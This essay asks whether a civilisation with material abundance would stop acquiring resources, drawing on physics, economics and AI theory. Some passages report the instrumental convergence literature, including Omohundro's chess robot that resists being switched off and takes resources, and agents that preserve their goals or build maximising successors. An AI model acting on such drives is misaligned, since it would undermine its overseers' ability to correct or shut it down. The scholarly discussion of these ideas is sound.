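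Computers are therefore hard to keep both cold and densely packed unless they use little power. A patient civilisation could reduce their power use by running them slowly. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, when a civilisation's own heat sets its temperature, the total computation it gets from a fixed store of energy rises with the fourth root of the time it spends using that energy. Taking ten thousand times as long would yield ten times as much computation.

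Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to restore its original state. But it must still clear memory for new results and correct occasional errors, so even a civilisation with nearly perfect computers would eventually use up a finite supply of energy.

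### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation that waits will have colder surroundings. As the universe expands, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang falls exponentially. After about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below 2.67 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K, the temperature of a faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces. The surroundings can't get colder than this. At that temperature, Landauer's limit would allow each joule to erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today.

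Sandberg and colleagues infer that a civilisation seeking as much computation as possible should save its energy until the universe has cooled almost as far as it ever will. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot season. Energy equivalent to the Earth's mass, used in that era, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. They think it would also be reasonable to start when the background temperature reaches 10<sup>−8</sup> K, in about 270 billion years, because quantum effects would by then cause more errors than heat does. The same amount of energy would then power about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

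A sleeping civilisation would be hard to detect, but it would still want resources. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that the civilisation expands over a large volume before it sleeps. It can't postpone this because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies out of reach. They estimate that settlers travelling outwards at close to the speed of light could send home about 2,700 times the mass of their original supercluster, if all matter were usable as fuel.

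Sandberg and colleagues also consider civilisations that stay at home. Members with bounded wants could satisfy them with only local resources by waiting for the universe to cool. Such a civilisation would support the claim that abundance ends acquisition, but Sandberg and colleagues consider staying at home risky because more expansive civilisations might be around.

Waiting also requires keeping the stored resources very safe. If value is proportional to computation, waiting 1.4 trillion years for a 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the store averages less than about one in 20 billion per year. Sandberg and colleagues note that minds able to pause themselves would not experience the delay. That addresses impatience, but the store could still be lost to theft or accident.

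Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. The aestivation argument assumes that a computer must send its entropy into the background radiation. But the present universe has many objects that are not in equilibrium, such as hot stars and cold planets, which can also absorb entropy. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits and leave the entropy in the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far from equilibrium the objects were at the start. A civilisation therefore loses nothing by using these objects now, as long as it keeps its heat out of the background radiation.

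Waiting helps only at the end, when everything the civilisation controls has reached one temperature and the background is the only colder thing left. If that common temperature is T<sub>R</sub> and the background is at T, the number of bits the civilisation can still erase is proportional to

T<sub>R</sub>/T − 1 − ln(T<sub>R</sub>/T).

With T<sub>R</sub> at 300 K, this is about 94 if the civilisation acts when the background is at 3 K and 992 if it waits until 0.3 K. At this stage the civilisation would gain by waiting, as Sandberg and colleagues say. But Bennett and colleagues show that it can postpone this stage by enclosing part of the background radiation in a container and using that as another store. It has to wait only once it has taken control of all the matter within reach and used it up.

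The cooling background therefore gives a civilisation another reason to take as much of the universe as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out some effects of an expanding universe, such as the thinning of the background radiation. Still, both sides expect a civilisation that wants computation to gather everything it can reach, and disagree only about when it should use what it gathers.

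### How efficiency changes the value of resources

Efficiency multiplies what each unit of resources can do, and this can make further units more valuable. Let η be the useful work that a civilisation gets from each unit of resources. With R units it gets ηR of useful work, and its members place a value of V(ηR) on the result. The marginal value of resources is then

η × V′(ηR).

A rise in η increases the first factor, because each new unit does more useful work. It may reduce the second, because members already have more useful work done for them. The table shows the combined effect of a hundredfold gain in efficiency on a civilisation that uses the output of one star. For bounded value, the halfway point k is now measured in useful work, where one unit is the work the star's output could do before the gain.

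| How members value useful work | Marginal value of resources after the gain |
|---|---|
| Linear | 100 times higher |
| Logarithmic | Unchanged |
| Bounded, far from satisfied (k = 100) | About 25 times higher |
| Bounded, nearly satisfied (k = 10<sup>−6</sup>) | 100 times lower |
| Threshold, already passed | Still zero |

Greater efficiency weakens the motive for acquiring more only if members already have nearly enough. Even then, in the bounded formula it hardly changes the case for sending a probe, because it has the same effect as making members easier to satisfy.

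The same technology would make expansion easier. A civilisation that could build efficient computers atom by atom could presumably also build small probes using few resources. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated in earlier work that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send colonisation devices to nearly every planetary system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

Efficiency gains are also finite, so demand could eventually outgrow them. If demand for computation grew by 2 per cent a year, it would cancel a hundredfold gain in 233 years. Even a gain of 10<sup>30</sup> would last only about 3,500 years, a tiny fraction of the time the civilisation would have to wait for it.

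### The rebound effect

In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. When people respond to greater efficiency by using more of a service, they lose some of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If people use so much more of the service that total consumption of the resource rises, there is no saving at all.

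The economists Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler studied a Mexican programme that helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones between 2009 and 2012. Households that replaced a refrigerator used 8 per cent less electricity, about a quarter of the saving that earlier analyses had predicted. Those that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before.

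The difference between the two appliances makes sense, because a refrigerator has to keep food cold all day almost regardless of what electricity costs. People had been putting up with some heat to save money, so they could run their air conditioners for longer once cooling became cheaper. Part of the shortfall for refrigerators came from many of the new ones being larger or having extra features, rather than from a change in behaviour.

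If efficiency rises by a factor of η and people want w times as much useful work, their use of resources changes by a factor of w/η, so it falls whenever w is smaller than η. A civilisation that wanted to run a fixed number of minds at a fixed speed would need half as much energy each time its computers became twice as efficient. The same would be true of one whose members wanted only a certain level of comfort. Efficiency lowers total demand in these cases because the task is fixed or the wants have a limit, so anyone who argues that efficiency will reduce demand still has to show that wants level off.

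### Scenarios for the next thousand years

Forecasters usually treat growth in energy use and growth in territory as one process, a habit the Kardashev scale encourages. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) tried to imagine a wider range of futures. They listed two kinds of economy, four of politics and two of society, which combine in 16 ways, and paired these with 360 combinations of five features of technology to get 5,760 possible futures.

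They then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pairing, and the researchers made the decisions. They grouped similar cases, which left ten scenarios. For each one, they worked out how people would meet needs such as subsistence, protection and leisure, and used this to estimate the population and technology of every settled planet a thousand years from now.

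Energy use is stable at the end of five of the ten scenarios and still growing in four, while one scenario alternates between growth and collapse. Five of the ten have an economy in which most resources are effectively unlimited, so they are the closest to material abundance. For comparison, present-day energy use is about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year.

| Scenario with plentiful resources | Population | Energy use per year | Growth at the end |
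|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 4 billion | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules | None |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules | None |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules | None |
| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules | None |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 10<sup>25</sup> joules | 0.98 per cent a year |

Four of these civilisations have stopped growing, though three of them have settlements or industry beyond Earth. The one still growing, Deus Ex Machina, has the fastest growth of all ten scenarios. Its sentient AI systems leave Earth to humans, build large structures across the solar system and explore other stars, intending to expand there.

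In a follow-up, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere: Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) conclude that no scenario combines rapid expansion with energy-intensive growth, meaning that energy use always grows far more slowly than the volume of space from which a civilisation can draw resources. This holds even in the Deus Ex Machina scenario, where energy use grows about 17,000-fold in a thousand years, because the radius of the region the civilisation can use grows about three million-fold. The civilisation still uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The finding suggests that a civilisation could spread widely while using little energy, which is different from having no interest in spreading.

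Haqq-Misra and colleagues call these projected scenarios plausible but do not rank their probability, so four stable cases out of five do not mean that an abundant civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of stopping. They also acknowledge that other researchers could use the same method and arrive at different scenarios. *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* adds that the lag in energy use may reflect a bias in the method, because every scenario keeps Earth's biosphere and a human species much like today's.

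In every scenario, each person uses 75 gigajoules a year, the same frugal allowance that Kopparapu and colleagues used in their solar-panel calculation. This is the most important assumption for the claim about abundance. Haqq-Misra and colleagues justify it by supposing that new uses for energy and gains in efficiency will cancel out. Energy use can therefore grow only when the population does, so the scenarios can't show whether people with more efficient machines would be content to use no more energy than before. The scenarios also cover only the first thousand years. If energy use in Deus Ex Machina kept growing at the same rate, it would equal the Sun's whole output about 2,100 years after that.

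## Uses for resources after wants are met

People who want no more energy for their own comfort may still want it as a means to something else, which philosophers call an instrumental reason. A hermit who cares only about one small garden has an instrumental reason to store seed, water and tools. Such reasons challenge premise 2 of the claim, that only unmet wants lead members to acquire more. They don't depend on competition, so they could lead even an agent with no rivals to acquire more if it keeps looking for better ways to reach its goals.

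### A means to almost any goal

The modern form of this argument comes from AI research. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't play, and it would try to take resources that helped it play. He lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and argues that more of them would help with almost any goal.

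Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (things it wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these intermediate goals. Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so we can't assume that very advanced minds will stop acquiring resources as they grow wiser. But a highly intelligent agent could also have the final goal of leaving other stars alone.

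Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence outside any competitive society would want only enough computing power to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world. He grants that people gather much of their wealth for social reasons, such as status and friendship, which such an agent might not have. But he argues that with mature technology it could turn basic resources into something useful for almost any goal, and could obtain distant resources using very few of its own.

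### What a surplus could do

Bostrom suggests that an agent could use extra computing power to think faster or for longer. Faster thought would not take a whole galaxy, because signals would take too long to cross it. Thinking for longer is a better reason to acquire resources. A civilisation that wants the same comforts every year, for ever, needs ten times as much stored energy to last ten times as long. The value it places on stored energy therefore rises in proportion to the amount, even though its wants in any one year are limited.

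A civilisation that can meet all its present wants may still not have enough for the distant future. How soon it would run short depends on how much it uses. If people could store all the energy the Sun will emit over the next five billion years, it would support humanity's present energy use for about 10<sup>23</sup> years. Ćirković's city-state, which uses its star's whole output as it arrives, would need another source after those five billion years.

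A surplus could also support additional lives, physical or simulated, if the agent valued them. An agent with almost any goal would want backup systems and defences to protect its progress.

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to defend the planet and to build computers that looked for better ways to run it. But each increase in computing might improve its plans much less than the last. Suppose that running the planet well involves many yes-or-no choices that affect one another, and that the agent can find the best combination only by trying them all. Each additional choice doubles the computing needed, so going from one star to a whole galaxy would let the agent handle only about 36 more choices. Real problems usually have shortcuts, but the remaining improvements might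 still be tiny. Bostrom accepts that returns may decline steeply, but he expects the agent to keep acquiring resources because they would also keep getting easier to acquire.

### Launch costs

That expectation depends on self-replicating probes. An agent able to make them would need to build and launch only one successful probe to gradually settle much of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lived there.

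In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate the energy needed for an even more ambitious plan, in which the home system sends probes directly to every galaxy within reach. They assume that the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams. This is tiny by present engineering standards, but an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. A fixed launcher would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only to slow down.

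The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined from Mercury. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would accelerate and use up the whole planet in about 31 years.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect enough energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
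| Fission | 50 per cent | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80 per cent | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99 per cent | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures include spare probes to allow for collisions with dust, two for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. Launching one fission probe would take about 10<sup>21</sup> joules, more than humanity now uses in a year and a half. The swarm would collect that much in eight microseconds, so the project would take only a tiny share of the energy available to a civilisation that already used the full output of its star.

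The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With a self-copying payload of 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. If the space between galaxies held ten times as many large dust particles, it might be hard for probes to travel beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. The plan also needs a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, which nobody has built. Still, 11,400 years of collecting energy is a small commitment for a civilisation that expects to last for billions of years.

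Impatience limits expansion less than it might seem to. Bostrom imagines an agent that discounts the future exponentially, while the speed of light lets its resources grow much more slowly than exponentially. Distant gains are then worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would spend on them at that distant time. Suppose it launches a probe at time t at a cost of c, gains G after a journey of length τ, and discounts at a rate r. The launch is worthwhile if

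G × e<sup>−r(t + τ)</sup> > c × e<sup>−rt</sup>, or G × e<sup>−rτ</sup> > c.

The launch date t drops out, so a choice that makes sense today will make equal sense in a hundred million years.

The length of each journey could still keep an impatient agent within its own galaxy. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to reach it. Even if the agent stood to gain 10<sup>40</sup> times the resources it spent, it would not send the probe if it discounted future gains by more than about 0.002 per cent a year. It could still spread across the Milky Way by making shorter journeys from star to star.

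### Spare sites as insurance

Armstrong and Sandberg think that rational concern for survival may lead civilisations to spread. A civilisation living around a few neighbouring stars could lose everything to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst. Even people whose wants can be fully met have a strong reason to spread, because an extra site protects everything they already have. Once their wants are met, they value the surplus resources they would use for the site less, but they still value the lives it protects just as much.

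Spare sites work like the independent attempts in Vallstrom's example of redundancy. If a civilisation has n sites and each independently survives some period with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and adding another site raises that chance by p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 0.9, a second site raises the chance from 90 to 99 per cent, a third raises it to 99.9 per cent, and each further site adds a tenth as much as the one before.

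To compare this gain with the output a new site requires, suppose that the period is a million years and that members value surviving it as much as they value a million years of their collectors' output. Each new site takes two of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, or about 15 microseconds of that output. Another site is therefore worth adding as long as it raises the chance of survival by more than about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, the ratio of 15 microseconds to a million years.

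| Chance that one site survives | Sites that cut the chance of total loss to one in a million | Sites worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 6 | 19 |
| 50 per cent | 20 | 60 |
| 10 per cent | 132 | about 380 |
| 1 per cent | 1,375 | about 3,700 |

Even when each site is almost certain to fail, insurance justifies only a few thousand sites in a galaxy of hundreds of billions of stars. Probes that take fewer resources to build hardly raise the number. If a site took a millionth of the resources, the civilisation in the top row would want 25 sites instead of 19.

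The number of sites need not grow quickly, as long as survivors replace lost sites. If each of twelve sites has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given million years, the chance of losing all twelve in the same million years is one in a trillion. Over a trillion years, the risk would be about one in a million.

These figures depend heavily on the sites failing independently. If some disaster has a 1 per cent chance of destroying every site at once, no number of sites can raise the chance of survival above 99 per cent. A flaw in the machines that run all the sites, or a war between the sites, could cause such a disaster. Shared dangers are a stronger reason to put sites further apart and make them less alike than to add more of the same kind. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending probes at high speed to galaxies that the expansion of the universe will soon carry out of reach, where a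 war at home could not spread. A cautious civilisation might therefore travel very far while using little of the resources it passed.

However, the calculation assumes that the civilisation must use some of its own resources for every site. If one self-replicating probe can found all the others, further sites require nothing more from the people at home, and each still makes them very slightly safer. Insurance could then lead to a full galaxy of sites rather than a few dozen, unless the civilisation has some other reason to make the probes stop copying themselves.

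### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal might never stop acquiring resources. He imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Then it could check again, in case the first check was mistaken.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and that each independent check corrects nine faults in ten. The chance of a remaining fault is 0.1 per cent after one check and one in a trillion after ten. Because it never reaches zero, an agent that cares only about maximising its expected success will prefer another check to doing nothing.

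A civilisation that values resources only up to some threshold has no reason to take another star if it is certain that it has passed the threshold and will stay above it. Even slight doubt about either gives it a small reason to take the star.

But the example works only if further checks have no relevant drawback, as Bostrom says, and the agent has nothing better to do. Even a tiny, constant drawback to each check would soon outweigh the benefit. If each check did harm equal to a trillionth of the value of success, the agent should stop after ten. It might also run out of independent checks, since a fault in its memory could mislead every test in the same way.

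There is also a philosophical question about how much such a small reason should count. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success promotes a goal, then an agent that set out to make 32 paperclips still promotes its goal by checking them for the thousandth time. Most people would say the job was finished long before that, and a civilisation that thought about its goals the way most people do would stop.

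### Costs that a surplus can't cover

The case for endless acquisition is weakest when expansion means giving up something other than resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what would be rational to pursue, which writers often conflate. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

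Gallow argues that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that costs fall with intelligence is already assuming something about what the agent wants. This is a good reply to the claim that a very advanced agent would find everything easy, if the cost is distraction or harm to a place. It has less force against Armstrong and Sandberg's energy figures, which don't depend on anyone's preferences, although an agent that hated launching probes would still count every launch as a loss.

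A distant settlement might also become a rival, because its inhabitants would make their own decisions and people at home could not correct them quickly. Suppose each new site has a one-in-a-million chance of turning against the others and destroying them all. In the insurance example with p at 0.9, a seventh site would raise the chance of survival by slightly less than one in a million, so the civilisation should stop at six sites instead of 19. The risk would be far too small to deter a single voyage, but it would still rule out filling the galaxy for the sake of safety.

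Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would reduce this risk. The home system would send probes directly to each galaxy, and each arrival would send probes directly to the surrounding stars, so every colony would be at most two steps from the original culture. Values would have fewer chances to drift than in a long chain of settlements. But copying errors are not the only reason values change, and settlers who lived apart for a billion years could change a great deal without founding any new colonies.

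Expansion might also attract the attention of dangerous rivals, and a civilisation that knows of none can't be sure that none exist. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, because the probes are small and would give off noticeable radiation only briefly as they slowed down. Under their discreet plan, the civilisation would collect energy around one star or from small installations in perhaps a dozen systems. It could then hold many sites without being seen, but using the full output of all those stars would produce a great deal of waste heat, which could reveal it. Fear of discovery is therefore a better reason to leave resources unused than to avoid sending probes.

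Finally, some people in such a civilisation might value leaving places untouched, as many humans value wilderness. Each new star system they entered would leave less untouched. If their wants were nearly met, they would gain little from more resources, and this preference, even if mild, could outweigh that gain.

Bostrom lists exceptions of his own. Expansion may not be worthwhile if spaceflight uses too many resources or if the agent can't turn raw matter into something useful. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. One that suspects other superintelligences exist faces strategic questions that Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands. If an agent suspects that it lives in a computer simulation, its best course would depend on what it thinks the simulation is for.

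He also considers a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival able to resist it. A singleton might decline to develop a technology because it foresaw no use for it, had promised not to, or had a final value that ruled it out. It might also worry about its own stability. A world government, for example, might avoid technologies that would help rebels or make its collapse more dangerous. Self-replicating probes could be one such technology, since they would give any group that controlled them a way to leave.

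### Agents that accept "good enough"

The paperclip agent keeps checking because it maximises. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed an agent that instead "satisfices", carrying out any plan that passes a set standard. If the standard were a 99.9 per cent chance of having made 32 paperclips, one successful check in the example above would be enough. Many people seem to live more like satisficers than maximisers, at least in some parts of their lives.

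Omohundro gives a reason to think such agents would not last. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever without becoming better off. He argues that an AI system able to improve itself would look for all such weaknesses and remove as many as its resources allowed, until it behaved like an agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

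This reasoning does not rule out contentment. An agent's values can be consistent even if nothing above some threshold adds value. Such an agent can maximise its values without wanting a second star, provided it has no doubt that it has reached the threshold. Bostrom also notes that agents lose little by keeping their inconsistencies if they don't expect to meet anyone able to exploit them. This applies to an agent with no rivals.

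A civilisation that is willing to stop acquiring resources may still not stop. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that a satisficing agent, which accepts any outcome that is good enough, could reach one by building a powerful second agent that maximises. An agent that wants 32 paperclips could make them and stop, but it could also meet its standard while converting the galaxy into paperclip inspectors. A satisficing civilisation would also need a preference for modest plans, or a habit of trying the easiest plans first.

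### Formal results on acquiring resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to state the conditions under which a maximising agent must acquire resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and adds these values. Its actions may need resources, and it can use resources from one region in another.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and yields some extra. A solar panel is an example because it repays the energy used to build it. The paper's first theorem concerns a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. If a cheap lunch is available there and would not interfere with one of the agent's best plans elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. The agent need not choose that plan. Under the second theorem,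 though, it must take the resources if they would let it achieve strictly more elsewhere than it could without them.

The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's total value. If the region's resources would add more than Δu to what the agent could achieve elsewhere, every best plan still takes them. A wish to leave the region untouched therefore protects it only if the agent values that at least as much as what the resources would add elsewhere.

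Benson-Tilsen and Soares use these results to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that having plenty of resources elsewhere is no reason for an agent to ignore a particular place. An agent that could use more would take from both places, unless taking from this one used more resources than it yielded.

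The theorems leave the question of satiation open, though, because the second and third apply only to an agent that could do better with more resources. In a toy example from the same paper, each region contains bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. While enough 0s remain in the regions it cares about, it will destroy nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about. Once every bit it cares about is a 1, it has abundance and no reason to destroy anything else. In this example, however, the bits never decay and the agent is never unsure about them. If the 1s sometimes changed back to 0s, the agent would need a reserve of energy to repair them.

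Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Random desires don't favour acquiring resources in general, because the agent may as easily dislike acquiring them as like having them.

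When one choice leads to others, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping later choices open. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a one-in-ten chance that the first prize is its favourite, so nine times in ten it will wait. This bias is different from a bias towards power or survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and only playing can lead to further choices. An agent with random desires will often play.

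The bias towards open choices could be a reason for a civilisation to stay at home until the expansion of the universe begins to put too many galaxies out of reach, even though more resources usually allow more projects. It can still leave after a thousand years at home, but it may be unable to recall self-replicating probes once it has released them. Gallow also finds that agents often have reason to preserve their present desires. This would help a contented civilisation stay contented, as premise 4 requires, but it would equally help an expansionist one stay expansionist.

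*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) comes closer to supporting Bostrom. Tarsney also draws goals at random, but assumes that agents care only about final outcomes, not the acts that lead to them. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If the wider range includes all of the narrower one and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If it extends the narrower range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as energy could have this effect, but admits that treating them as useful for every possible end is a considerable idealisation.

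Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such choices by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, which finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible, should choose the first option, which guarantees a perfect outcome, while the second gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. A "hard to please" agent, which likes only one outcome, should choose the second, which gives that outcome a one in four chance instead of one in nine.

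A civilisation with material abundance and satiable values resembles an agent that is easy to please. It would spend its surplus on insurance against a few disasters and would care much less about gaining the power to achieve something extraordinary. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents, but allows an exception for those whose prospects without it are already very good.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Predicting expansion into empty space requires only a weaker thesis, because a probe can land on a lifeless asteroid without anyone losing anything. But theorems that treat goals as random can't settle even the weaker thesis. A civilisation's goals come from its history and choices, so we would learn far more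 about whether it would expand from evidence of what its members want, including whether they mind disturbing other worlds.

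## Competition between those who expand and those who do not

An agent with no rivals can stop acquiring resources once it decides it has enough, but a civilisation of many independent groups stops only if every group decides this. If one small group keeps expanding, selection can leave it with most of the resources, however content the others are.

### How a tiny minority catches up

Brown (2000) made this argument in *Kardeshev is pre-Spike thinking*, a message to the Extropians, an email list for people interested in future technology. Brown wrote that even a "99.999999999% pure population of 'voluntary' non-replicators" would end up as "an environment dominated by industrious replicators". The only exception Brown allowed was a civilisation without individual variation, in which many bodies act as one mind.

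Brown's figure leaves one part in 10<sup>11</sup> for the replicators. In a population of ten billion, that is less than one person, so it is easier to think of it as a share of resources. Suppose that a contented majority uses the full output of its star and never takes more. A minority starts with 10<sup>−11</sup> times as much and adds 1 per cent a year. If s is the minority's starting amount as a fraction of the majority's, and g is its annual growth rate, the two are level after

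t = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g) years,

which is about 2,500 years in this case. After 2,000 years the minority would still hold less than half of 1 per cent of the total, so the majority might see no reason to worry. But the minority would then need only about 900 years to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

The minority's starting size has little effect on how long it takes to catch up with the majority. If it began with a thousand times as much, it would catch up only about 700 years sooner. Its growth rate matters far more, since at 0.1 per cent a year it would need about 25,000 years. If the majority is also growing, the time depends on the difference between the two rates.

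### What selection requires

The argument needs four conditions.

1. Groups differ in how much they want to expand.
2. Their descendants, copies or recruits tend to inherit the difference.
3. Unused resources are within reach, and a group that takes them can multiply.
4. Nobody is both able and willing to stop the groups that expand.

These conditions are modest. The economist Robin Hanson, to whom Brown was replying, had pointed out that not every culture or individual has to want more, as long as some cultures let some of their members pursue goals for which more resources are useful.

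The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects most technological utopias to meet the conditions for selection. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he responds to Bostrom's idea of a "plastic" world, in which people can have almost anything they want at once. Schwitzgebel argues that an AI system able to copy itself, and to bind its copies to a stable design, would start an evolutionary lineage. If its copies multiplied faster than they died, their numbers would grow exponentially until they reached limits. He guesses that a future without evolutionary competition would be unstable, because one such lineage would be enough to start the competition.

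Machines might inherit a motive more faithfully than children do. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog about the long-term future, points out that computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so mutations should be far rarer than in living things. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, says that probes could fill the galaxy by copying themselves roughly 100 billion times in total. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer.

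If groups pass on their goals accurately and all of them start out content, few expanders will appear by accident. But if one group already wants to expand, its descendants will probably want to as well, and selection can act on that initial difference without a steady supply of new mutations.

The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. In the message *Evolution*, Hanson (2003) rejected Robert Bradbury's suggestion that advanced life naturally loses its desire to spread, replying that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate weakly, selection will decide which kinds of settler prevail.

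### Growth at a limited speed

The calculation above lets the minority grow exponentially for ever, which is impossible. Once it has used up the spare resources at home, it has to travel to get more. Suppose that stars are spread evenly, with n of them in each cubic light-year, and that the edge of the settled region moves outwards at a constant speed v. After t years the region is a sphere of radius vt, and it contains

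N = (4/3)πn(vt)<sup>3</sup>

stars. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t a year. This is 1 per cent after 300 years, but only 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

Exponential growth in energy use runs into the same light-speed limit as exponential population growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that energy demand growing steadily from today's level would reach this limit in about 4,400 years at 1 per cent a year, and in less than 240 years at 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI.

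If its ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation can no longer grow by 1 per cent a year once it reaches a radius of about 30 light-years. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth, and the same density gives about 400 within 30. The table applies this limit to the minority that starts with 10<sup>−11</sup> of a star's output. For simplicity, it treats every star as equal to the Sun.

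| Years | Expanders' stars, no speed limit | Expanders' stars, a tenth of light speed | Majority's share with the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 99.6 per cent |
| 2,545 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 3,000 | 92 | 92 | 1 per cent |
| 4,000 | 1.9 million | 23,000 | 0.004 per cent |
| 10,000 | about 10<sup>32</sup> | 5.6 million | 0.00002 per cent |

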